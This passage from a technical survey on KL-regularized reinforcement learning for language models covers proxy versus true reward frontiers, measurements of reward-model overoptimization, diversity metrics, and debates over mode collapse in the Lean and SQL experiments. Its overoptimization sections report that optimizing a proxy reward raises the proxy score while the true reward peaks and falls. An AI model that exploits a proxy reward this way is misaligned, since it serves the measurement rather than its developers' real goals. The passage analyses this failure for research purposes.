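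Suppose a model matches the target except that it never produces a group of texts that has 5% of the target's probability, and that this group has the same average reward as the rest. The excess KL is then −log 0.95, or about 0.05 nats, which is smaller than the sampling error in many experiments. A model can therefore be on the frontier, within the error bars, even if it never produces a small group of texts that the target includes.

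### Two frontiers when the reward is a proxy

So far, the reward on the vertical axis has been the one that defines the target. Often that reward is a proxy, such as a model trained to predict human preferences, and the developer cares about a true reward that is impractical to measure on every text. Each reward has its own frontier, and a model can lie on the proxy's frontier while falling far below the true reward's.

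Suppose that only the third response in the toy example is good, with a true reward of 1, but the proxy gives it 1 and the fourth response 2. As the tilt towards the proxy strengthens, the average true reward rises from 0.10 to a peak of 0.15 at a KL of 0.41 nats, then falls towards zero. A target built from the true reward would reach 0.45 at the same KL. The proxy's targets all lie exactly on the proxy's frontier, including those with almost no true reward. According to *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), a model that matches the proxy's target falls short of the best true penalized objective by β times the KL from the proxy's target to the true one.

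An evaluator can predict this rise and fall before training by scoring the base samples with both rewards. The average of the true reward, with weights computed from the proxy, estimates the expected true reward under the proxy's target. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also give this formula and show that the loss can grow as β shrinks.

### Measurements of overoptimization since 2022

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they let a 6-billion-parameter reward model play the role of the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimized GPT-3-type models against each proxy with PPO or best-of-n. The proxy's score kept rising with KL, but the gold score rose, peaked and often fell. With d for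 the square root of the KL, and constants c₁ and c₂ fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d · (c₁ − c₂ · d)
reinforcement learning: d · (c₁ − c₂ · log d)

The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

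PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare how strongly different methods have optimized. The plot can still be used to measure distance from the target, because a change unrelated to the reward raises the KL without any useful optimization and so appears as excess KL over the frontier.

Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given KL, so it brought the models closer to the proxy's frontier. This closer approximation to the proxy's target did not measurably improve the gold score, which represents the true goal, at the same KL. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on the training settings.

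*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so these results are not evidence for the formula over the quadratic.

Aouad and colleagues studied how much a given amount of preference data can improve a model. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, where gold rewards are normally distributed, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. A developer should therefore raise the KL budget only in proportion to the logarithm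 of the number of comparisons. The measured reward peaks fit the square-root prediction well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fits that proxy almost as well, at 0.990, but the evidence for the square root is stronger for the larger proxies. Best-of-n and reweighted tilts gave the same pattern, but the researchers did not train any models against the proxies.

Khalaf and colleagues studied the same rise and fall when optimization happens only at inference time. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on the preferences of a larger reward model, then used them to choose among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In many runs, the true reward under best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson peaked and then declined as the number of samples grew. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the peak using a set of responses scored by both rewards. They also tested a softer version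 of best-of-n, which chooses among the samples with probabilities weighted by reward. With a well-chosen temperature, it reached the peak without the later decline. When the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, it was best not to optimize.

They also state a theorem that any bounded true reward either changes in one direction or has a single turning point, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the proxy and between the 99th and 99.5th, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-n, it averages 0.21 at n = 2, 0.05 at n = 10, 0.24 at n = 100 and 0.007 at n = 1,000. The theorem holds for best-of-n if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy's percentile increases. If it has another shape, a search that stops at the first peak may miss a higher one.

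Huang and colleagues built a sampler around a chi-squared penalty that avoids this decline. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics held steady as the number of samples grew. Its ideal output is not generally on the KL frontier, so a gap between the sampler and the frontier on the usual plot would not show that it performs poorly.

### Plotting against a stand-in reference

In their 2023 study of pretraining with human preferences, Korbak and colleagues drew a related plot to compare the standard pretraining objective with several that use feedback. Their 124-million-parameter models had no base model, so the horizontal axis was the estimated KL from GPT-3. The vertical axis was a misalignment score, such as the average probability that a text is toxic. Lower was better on both axes.

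Conditional training gave the best trade-off. It labels each segment of training text as good or bad with a special token, and the user later asks for good text by starting with the good token. It cut the toxicity score from 0.0141 under the standard objective to 0.0011, and no other feedback method beat it on either axis. It was also on the frontier for leaking personal information and for following a Python style guide. Discarding low-scoring documents did better on the style score alone, but had the largest KL on two of the three tasks. Weighting segments by e^{R/β}, the objective closest to an exponential tilt, improved the score only slightly and significantly increased the KL.

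"Frontier" here means the best of the models tried, not a theoretical limit. The excess-KL identity doesn't apply, because GPT-3 is not the distribution that these objectives tilt. The horizontal axis also measures divergence in the other direction, averaging over GPT-3's texts instead of the trained model's. This makes it sensitive to mode dropping, unlike the usual axis.

When two models are compared this way, GPT-3's own log-probabilities cancel, so the difference between the models' KLs is the difference in the average log-probability they give to GPT-3's texts. The choice of stand-in therefore determines which texts the models are compared on. The absolute distance mixes the effect of feedback with differences in size and training data, so even the model trained with the standard objective has a KL far from zero. The intended change may contribute very little to that distance. If 1.4%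 of the reference's texts were toxic, and a model reduced that to 0.1% but otherwise matched the reference, its KL would be 0.024 nats.

Two checks support the comparison. Replacing GPT-3 with InstructGPT gave very similar results in preliminary experiments, and conditional training largely preserved performance on language benchmarks. However, the two axes describe different samplers, which weakens the comparison. Korbak and colleagues scored texts sampled at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.9, but computed the KL using each model's full probabilities. A model trained with the standard objective on the same data would also have been a closer stand-in than GPT-3 for the untilted distribution. The 2025 and 2026 studies described above instead measure divergence from each model's own base.

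## Diversity metrics and what they can say about the target

A model can lie on the reward frontier and still never produce some texts that the target includes. Diversity metrics address this loss more directly by measuring how much a model's samples vary. Most of them need only the samples, so an evaluator can compute them for any model. But none of them measures distance to the target, and a higher value is not always better.

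### Six metrics

Entropy measures how unpredictable a model's texts are. For whole texts, it is H(π) = −E_π[log π(x)]. Dividing this by the average number of tokens gives the entropy per token. In the four-response example, H is 1.19 nats for the base model, 1.39 for the target and 1.09 for the trained model.

Entropy per token hardly changes when a model stops using one approach to a problem. Suppose a model picks one of five approaches at random with its first token and then writes 500 tokens. The choice adds log 5, or 1.61 nats, to the entropy of the text, but only 0.003 nats per token. A model that always took the same approach and varied its wording slightly more would have higher entropy per token.

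Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (sequences of n words) in a text divided by the total number. "The cat saw the cat" has three different words out of five, so its Distinct-1 is 0.6. If the metric is computed for each text and then averaged, it measures only repetition within a text, so a model that writes the same sentence every time gets a perfect score if no word occurs twice in it. Longer texts score lower because common words recur, so some researchers use an expectation-adjusted version, EAD, which divides by the number of different n-grams expected in a random text of the same length.

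Self-BLEU measures overlap between texts. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is the geometric mean of the shares of a text's n-grams that also occur in a set of reference texts, with a penalty for short texts. Self-BLEU scores each of m samples against all the others:

Self-BLEU = (1/m) · Σ_i BLEU(x_i, the other samples)

"The cat sat down" shares two of its four words and one of its three word pairs with "the cat ran off", so its BLEU-2 score is √(1/2 · 1/3), or 0.41. Adding "a dog sat down" to the references raises the score to 0.82. Matches are more likely in larger samples and longer texts, so evaluators should compare models only at equal sample sizes and similar text lengths. Self-BLEU stays low if a model repeats one idea in different words.

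Embedding similarity is meant to catch that case. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the metric is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of samples. Using more samples makes this average less noisy but doesn't change its expected value. Many embedding models cut off long inputs, so differences late in a text may not affect the result. Small groups of texts have little influence on the average. If texts from different groups have similarity 0 and texts from the same group have similarity 1, the expected average is the sum of the squared group shares, so a group with a 5% share contributes only 0.0025.

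The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different texts. The evaluator puts the similarities in an m × m matrix K, finds the eigenvalues λ of K/m, and computes exp(−Σ λ · log λ). Two texts with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75. The score would be 1 if the two texts were identical and 2 if they were unrelated. It cannot exceed the number of samples. Like embedding similarity, the score depends on which differences the embedding model captures, and it does not measure the quality of the texts.

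Pass@k does take account of correctness. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, which is 1 − (1 − s)^k for a pass rate of s. If c of n sampled attempts are correct, the unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct attempts out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

On a single problem, pass@k depends only on the pass rate, although researchers often treat it as a diversity metric at large k. A model that has memorized one proof per problem scores 100% at every k. Averaged over problems, pass@k reflects how evenly success is spread across them. A model that passes half the time on each of two problems has a pass@2 of 75%, while one that always solves the first and never the second has 50%, though both have a pass@1 of 50%. A problem with a pass rate of 1% has a pass@256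 of 92%, and one with a pass rate of 0.1% has 23%. A length limit also lowers pass@k, because unfinished answers fail.

Here are three of the metrics in the toy example, with the four responses treated as unrelated. In the last row, the fourth response's probability drops from 0.01 to 0.0001.

| Distribution | Entropy | Average similarity | Vendi score | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.19 | 0.34 | 3.3 | 0.22 |
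| Target | 1.39 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Trained model | 1.09 | 0.37 | 3.0 | 0.64 |
| Fourth response at 0.0001 | 1.04 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 1.78 |

The forward KL almost triples between the last two rows, and the diversity metrics barely move.

Sampling temperature affects all six metrics without any change to the model. At temperature 2, the trained model's entropy rises from 1.09 to 1.24 nats, which is higher than the base model's, but the fourth response still appears only 5.6% of the time. A higher temperature also tends to lower pass@1 and can raise pass@k at large k.

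The metrics can also disagree. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on chat prompts with a reward model and sampled ten responses to each test prompt. GRPO raised the EAD score from 0.41 to 0.50 but lowered embedding diversity (one minus the average similarity) from 0.220 to 0.193. The estimated number of distinct ideas among the ten responses stayed close to 4. The responses became more varied in wording but somewhat less varied in meaning, and the figures alone don't show which change moved the model towards its target.

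### The target's own diversity as the yardstick

The most diverse language model possible writes random tokens, so more diversity isn't always better. To match the target, a model should be as diverse as the target, whose diversity depends on β. In the toy example, the target's entropy is 1.39 nats at β = 0.72, falls to 1.19 at β = 0.36 and approaches 0.69 as β goes to 0, where only the last two responses remain. A model with an entropy of 1.39 is therefore as diverse as the first target but too diverse for the others. The base model's entropy is lower than the first target's and higher than the last one's, so it isn't a reliable reference either.

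A clear difference in diversity proves that a model has missed the target, but equal diversity is only weak evidence that it has matched it. At β = 0.36, the target gives the four responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The base model has the same probabilities in the opposite order, so it has the same entropy, average similarity and Vendi score, but its total variation distance from this target is 0.6.

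### Estimating it from base samples

When the reward is a filter, the base model's passing texts are exact target samples, and the evaluator can compute any metric on them directly. For an exponential tilt, the evaluator can resample:

1. Draw N texts from the base model and give each the weight e^{r/β}.
2. Pick m of them with replacement, with probability proportional to weight.
3. Compute the metric on these m texts, and on m texts from the trained model with the same temperature and length limit.
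4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to see how much the results vary.

Resampling can pick the same text twice, which makes the target look less diverse than it is. The chance that two picks are the same text is one divided by the effective sample size. With an effective sample size of 50, that is 2% of pairs, which hardly affects average similarity. Self-BLEU is much more sensitive, because a single duplicate gives a text the maximum score. If 50 texts share all the weight equally, a text in a resample of 100 has an 86% chance of having a duplicate, compared with 17% in a resample of 10. The resample size m should therefore be far smaller than the effective sample size. Rejection sampling avoids duplicates if the base model produces enough high-reward text.

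Entropy needs no resampling. Substituting the formula for p into the definition gives

H(p) = log Z − E_p[log a(x)] − E_p[r(x)]/β

and weighted base samples estimate all three terms. In the toy example they are 0.470 + 1.609 − 0.693 = 1.386. The target's pass@k is simpler still with a 0/1 reward, because the tilt multiplies the odds of passing by e^{1/β}.

As with the estimated frontier, base samples can miss texts that only the tilt makes common, and the target then looks too uniform.

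### The Lean experiment in full

The proof-writing experiment by Kruszewski and colleagues is the most detailed study of diversity with an explicit target. For each problem, the target is the base model restricted to proofs that the Lean verifier accepts. They trained models to minimize the α-divergence

D_α(π, p) = ( 1 − Σ π(x)^α · p(x)^{1−α} ) / ( α(1 − α) )

which approaches the forward KL as α goes to 0 and the reverse KL as α goes to 1. With s for the pass rate and π₊ for the model restricted to passing texts, they prove that

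D_α(π, p) = (1 − s^α)/(α(1 − α)) + s^α · D_α(π₊, p)

The first term penalizes failing texts and the second is the shape error. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, roughly as (1 − s)/(1 − α), while the second stays finite. Training with a divergence near the reverse KL therefore rewards the pass rate almost exclusively.

In the earlier example with two correct answers, the ranking of the models changes with α. The base model passes less often than the other two, which pass 90% of the time, but it has no shape error. At α = 0.1 it has the lowest divergence, 0.45 compared with 0.56 and 1.47. At α = 0.9 it has the highest, 3.47 compared with 1.33 and 1.78, so even the model that has nearly lost one of the answers counts as a better match than the base model.

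Four of the baselines, GRPO, RLOO, ReMax and GPG, are reinforcement learning algorithms run without a KL penalty. Another is GRPO with a strong KL penalty, β = 0.1. The remaining two encourage variety, one by rewarding pass@k and the other by giving extra credit to correct proofs that are unlikely under the model. The last column below is the entropy of the tactics, the commands that break a proof goal into simpler ones.

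| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Tactic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 |
| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% | 1.61 |
| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% | 1.86 |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% | 1.61 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 2.67 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% | 2.84 |
| Credit for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 2.13 |
| Matching, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 2.64 |
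| Matching, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 2.65 |
| Matching, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 2.62 |
| Matching, α = 0.75 | 64.8% | 86.5% | 2.52 |
| Matching, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 2.34 |
| Matching, α = 0.99 | 70.6% | 82.5% | 1.70 |
| Matching, α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% | 1.69 |
| Matching, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.57 |

The matching models lie along a frontier, where raising α increases pass@1 by about ten points and lowers pass@256 by five to seven. The trend is clearer than any single comparison, since one problem out of 200 is half a point and each pass@256 figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

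The base model overtakes GRPO by the 16th attempt, while the α = 0.25 model stays ahead of the base model throughout. Kruszewski and colleagues also sorted problems by pass rate. GRPO and α = 0.999 made many medium problems easy but left some others with no correct proof in 256 attempts. With α = 0.25 or the strong penalty, only three problems ended up with no correct proof.

The target itself has no such trade-off, since it never fails on a problem that the base model can solve and would therefore score 86.5% or more on both measures. The frontier consists of the models that these training runs reached, all of which are well short of the target.

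That includes the run with β = 0.1, which looks good on diversity. If the penalty applies to whole texts, this β multiplies the odds of passing by about 22,000, so the target would solve a problem 99% of the time if the base model solves it once in 256 attempts. The target's pass@1 over the test set would then be about 85%, while the trained model's was 60.7%. The model kept its variety largely because it had not moved far from the base.

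The entropy column has no target value to compare against. It appears to cover all 256 generated proofs, including the failures, so even the base model's figure of 2.81 is not the target's entropy. Computing entropy on the base model's correct proofs alone would supply the missing value. The pass@k-trained model has the highest entropy in the table but solves fewer problems than the α = 0.25 model.

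### Five solution styles

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, tested mode dropping more directly. They built a base model that answers database questions in SQL using five solution styles, each recognizable from how the answer begins. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 32 answers to each question and counted the styles. The base model used all five. After GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, most answers shared one style, while a forward-KL penalty preserved much more of the mixture. Counting known groups like this is often more informative than a general-purpose metric, which varied wording can keep high even when a group has disappeared.

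In their larger experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Bird collection of SQL problems and tested it on Bird, a second collection called Spider, and mathematics. The last column shows the average pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

| Method | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
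| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward-KL penalty | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

On Bird, the two penalties are nearly tied, and both do better than no penalty. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's view that the reverse KL speeds up the loss of diversity. The penalties differ much more on problems outside the training set. The SQL reward doesn't apply to mathematics questions, so the natural comparison there is with the base model, and the reverse-KL model scores 12 points below it.

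But the forward-KL method differs in more than its divergence. On problems that the base model solved in at least six of eight attempts, Li and colleagues train the model only to imitate correct answers sampled from the base model, with no reward. On the rest, they maximize reward with no penalty. The divergence is KL(a‖π), measured to the base model rather than to a tilted target. The two methods therefore pursue different distributions, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the divergence or the target made the difference. How the training problems are divided also matters. In a variant that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, applying both the reward and the divergence term to every problem raised pass@16 on Bird from 72.4 to 76.6, above the base model, but lowered greedy accuracy from 62.8 to 57.4.

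### The dispute over the cause

Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the target is sound and that the divergence causes the loss of diversity. The filtered target keeps all correct answers in their original relative proportions, but the reverse KL penalizes a model only slightly for dropping some of them. Li and colleagues also identify the reverse KL as a primary cause of the loss.

GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. The reverse KL's reputation for "mode seeking", they argue, comes from fitting distributions that are too simple, such as a single bell curve for data with two peaks. A flexible model that fully minimizes either KL ends up at the target. They therefore ask whether the target itself is diverse. For any two texts, its log-odds are

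log( p(x₁)/p(x₂) ) = log( a(x₁)/a(x₂) ) + ( r(x₁) − r(x₂) )/β

With β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^{100}, or about 10^43, so the target puts nearly all its probability on one answer. If the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the odds are those of the base model at every β, so an answer that was rare under the base model stays rare relative to the others.

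Switching to a forward-KL penalty doesn't restore the balance between texts with equal rewards. The optimum becomes β · a(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one, so these texts still keep their base odds. In the four-response example at β = 0.72, a model at this optimum passes 54% of the time instead of 50%. The gradient of this objective is provably not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target.

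The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* claims that the objective leads to collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used", both when the KL penalty is weak and when verifiable rewards are equal.

The argument is convincing for unequal rewards and a small β. Take 100 answers that are equally likely under the base model, with rewards 0.01 apart. At β = 0.001, the target gives the best answer more than 99.99% of the probability, so a model that always writes that answer has trained correctly. For equal rewards, the conclusion holds only if the base model already favours some correct answers heavily over others, a condition the 2025 version states. The target then inherits the base model's lack of diversity among correct answers, and a model that matches the target loses none of the diversity the base model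 had among them.

Their own test of the equal-reward case suggests that training often misses the target. They asked the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer equally if the format was right. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most of these settled on 1, which was more likely under the base model, so the rest must have settled on 2. The paper's text does not give the base model's odds, but if they were 70 to 30 among correctly formatted answers, the target's odds would be the same, and the collapsed runs would have missed it. Whatever the odds were, the target's are the same for every run, so runs that collapsed to different answers can't all have reached it.

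Their remedy raises the rewards of good but unlikely answers until all good answers are equally likely in the target. In many runs, the model then kept producing both numbers. But the remedy changes the target, and matching the new target exactly would not obviously be desirable. In this task, any reasoning text followed by a correctly formatted answer earns full reward, so a target that is uniform over such texts would consist almost entirely of random reasoning. In practice, the method adjusts the rewards only of texts that the model samples, which keeps it away from that extreme.

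Two papers from 2026 propose causes that fit neither side neatly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward itself and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. One simple mechanism can produce this collapse even with exact gradients. For a softmax over whole answers, a gradient step on the average reward raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to its current probability, so the likelier of two equally good answers becomes even more likely relative to the other.

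*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, by a co-author of the Lean study, emphasizes targets that the model cannot represent. A model can produce one memorized answer just by making one token likely at each position, but to spread probability correctly over all the passing texts, it has to coordinate its choices at every branching point. When β is small and the model cannot represent the target, producing the single answer is often the easier way to reach a high pass rate.

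### Two comparisons that separate the explanations

Papers on diversity loss usually compare the trained model with the base model, which mixes the two causes. Putting the target in between separates them:

H(a) − H(π) = [ H(a) − H(p) ] + [ H(p) − H(π) ]

The first bracket is the loss of diversity that the objective requires, and the second is the model's shortfall from the target. The same split works for any metric that the evaluator can estimate for all three distributions.

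*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* reports entropies for its 27-sequence problem of about 3.1 nats near the base model, 2.0 for the filtered target and 0.04 for the model trained with the smallest β. The target accounts for 1.1 nats of the drop in entropy, and the trained model's failure to reach the target accounts for almost 2. In the four-response example, the target's entropy is 0.19 higher than the base model's, and the trained model's is 0.30 lower than the target's. Comparing the trained model only with the base model would show a drop of 0.10, which is a third of the shortfall from the target.

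Different distributions can have the same entropy, so the evaluator should also estimate KL(π‖p) and KL(p‖π). If both are small and the target is much less varied than the base model, the target is the cause of the low diversity. Training with a different divergence won't help, and the developer would have to change β, the reward or the base model. If the target is varied and the model is far from it, the cause is the training or what the model can represent.

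When rewards are equal, the evaluator can compare counts without knowing Z. For the task with two numbers, the evaluator would count correctly formatted 1s and 2s from the base model and compare their ratio with the trained model's. For the five styles, the evaluator would compare each style's share of correct answers between the two models. A filtered target changes the base model's overall style shares only through differences in accuracy. If one style is correct 90% of the time and another 60%, the target multiplies the odds between them by 1.5. That is far too little to turn an even mixture of five styles into a single style, so if the base model's mixture was at all even and every style was reasonably accurate, the reverse-KL model had missed its target.

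A model may miss its target for reasons other than the reverse KL. The best evidence that the reverse KL is the cause comes from experiments that change the divergence and keep the target fixed. Go and colleagues did this with GPT-2, and the reverse-KL models were the least varied. Even then, the cause could be the path that training takes or the best solution that the model can represent. To tell these apart, Kruszewski and colleagues suggest, as future work, starting with a small α and raising it gradually. If the final model keeps more diversity than one trained at a high α from the start, the path matters. If both end up with the same coverage, the limit is probably the best solution available at that α.
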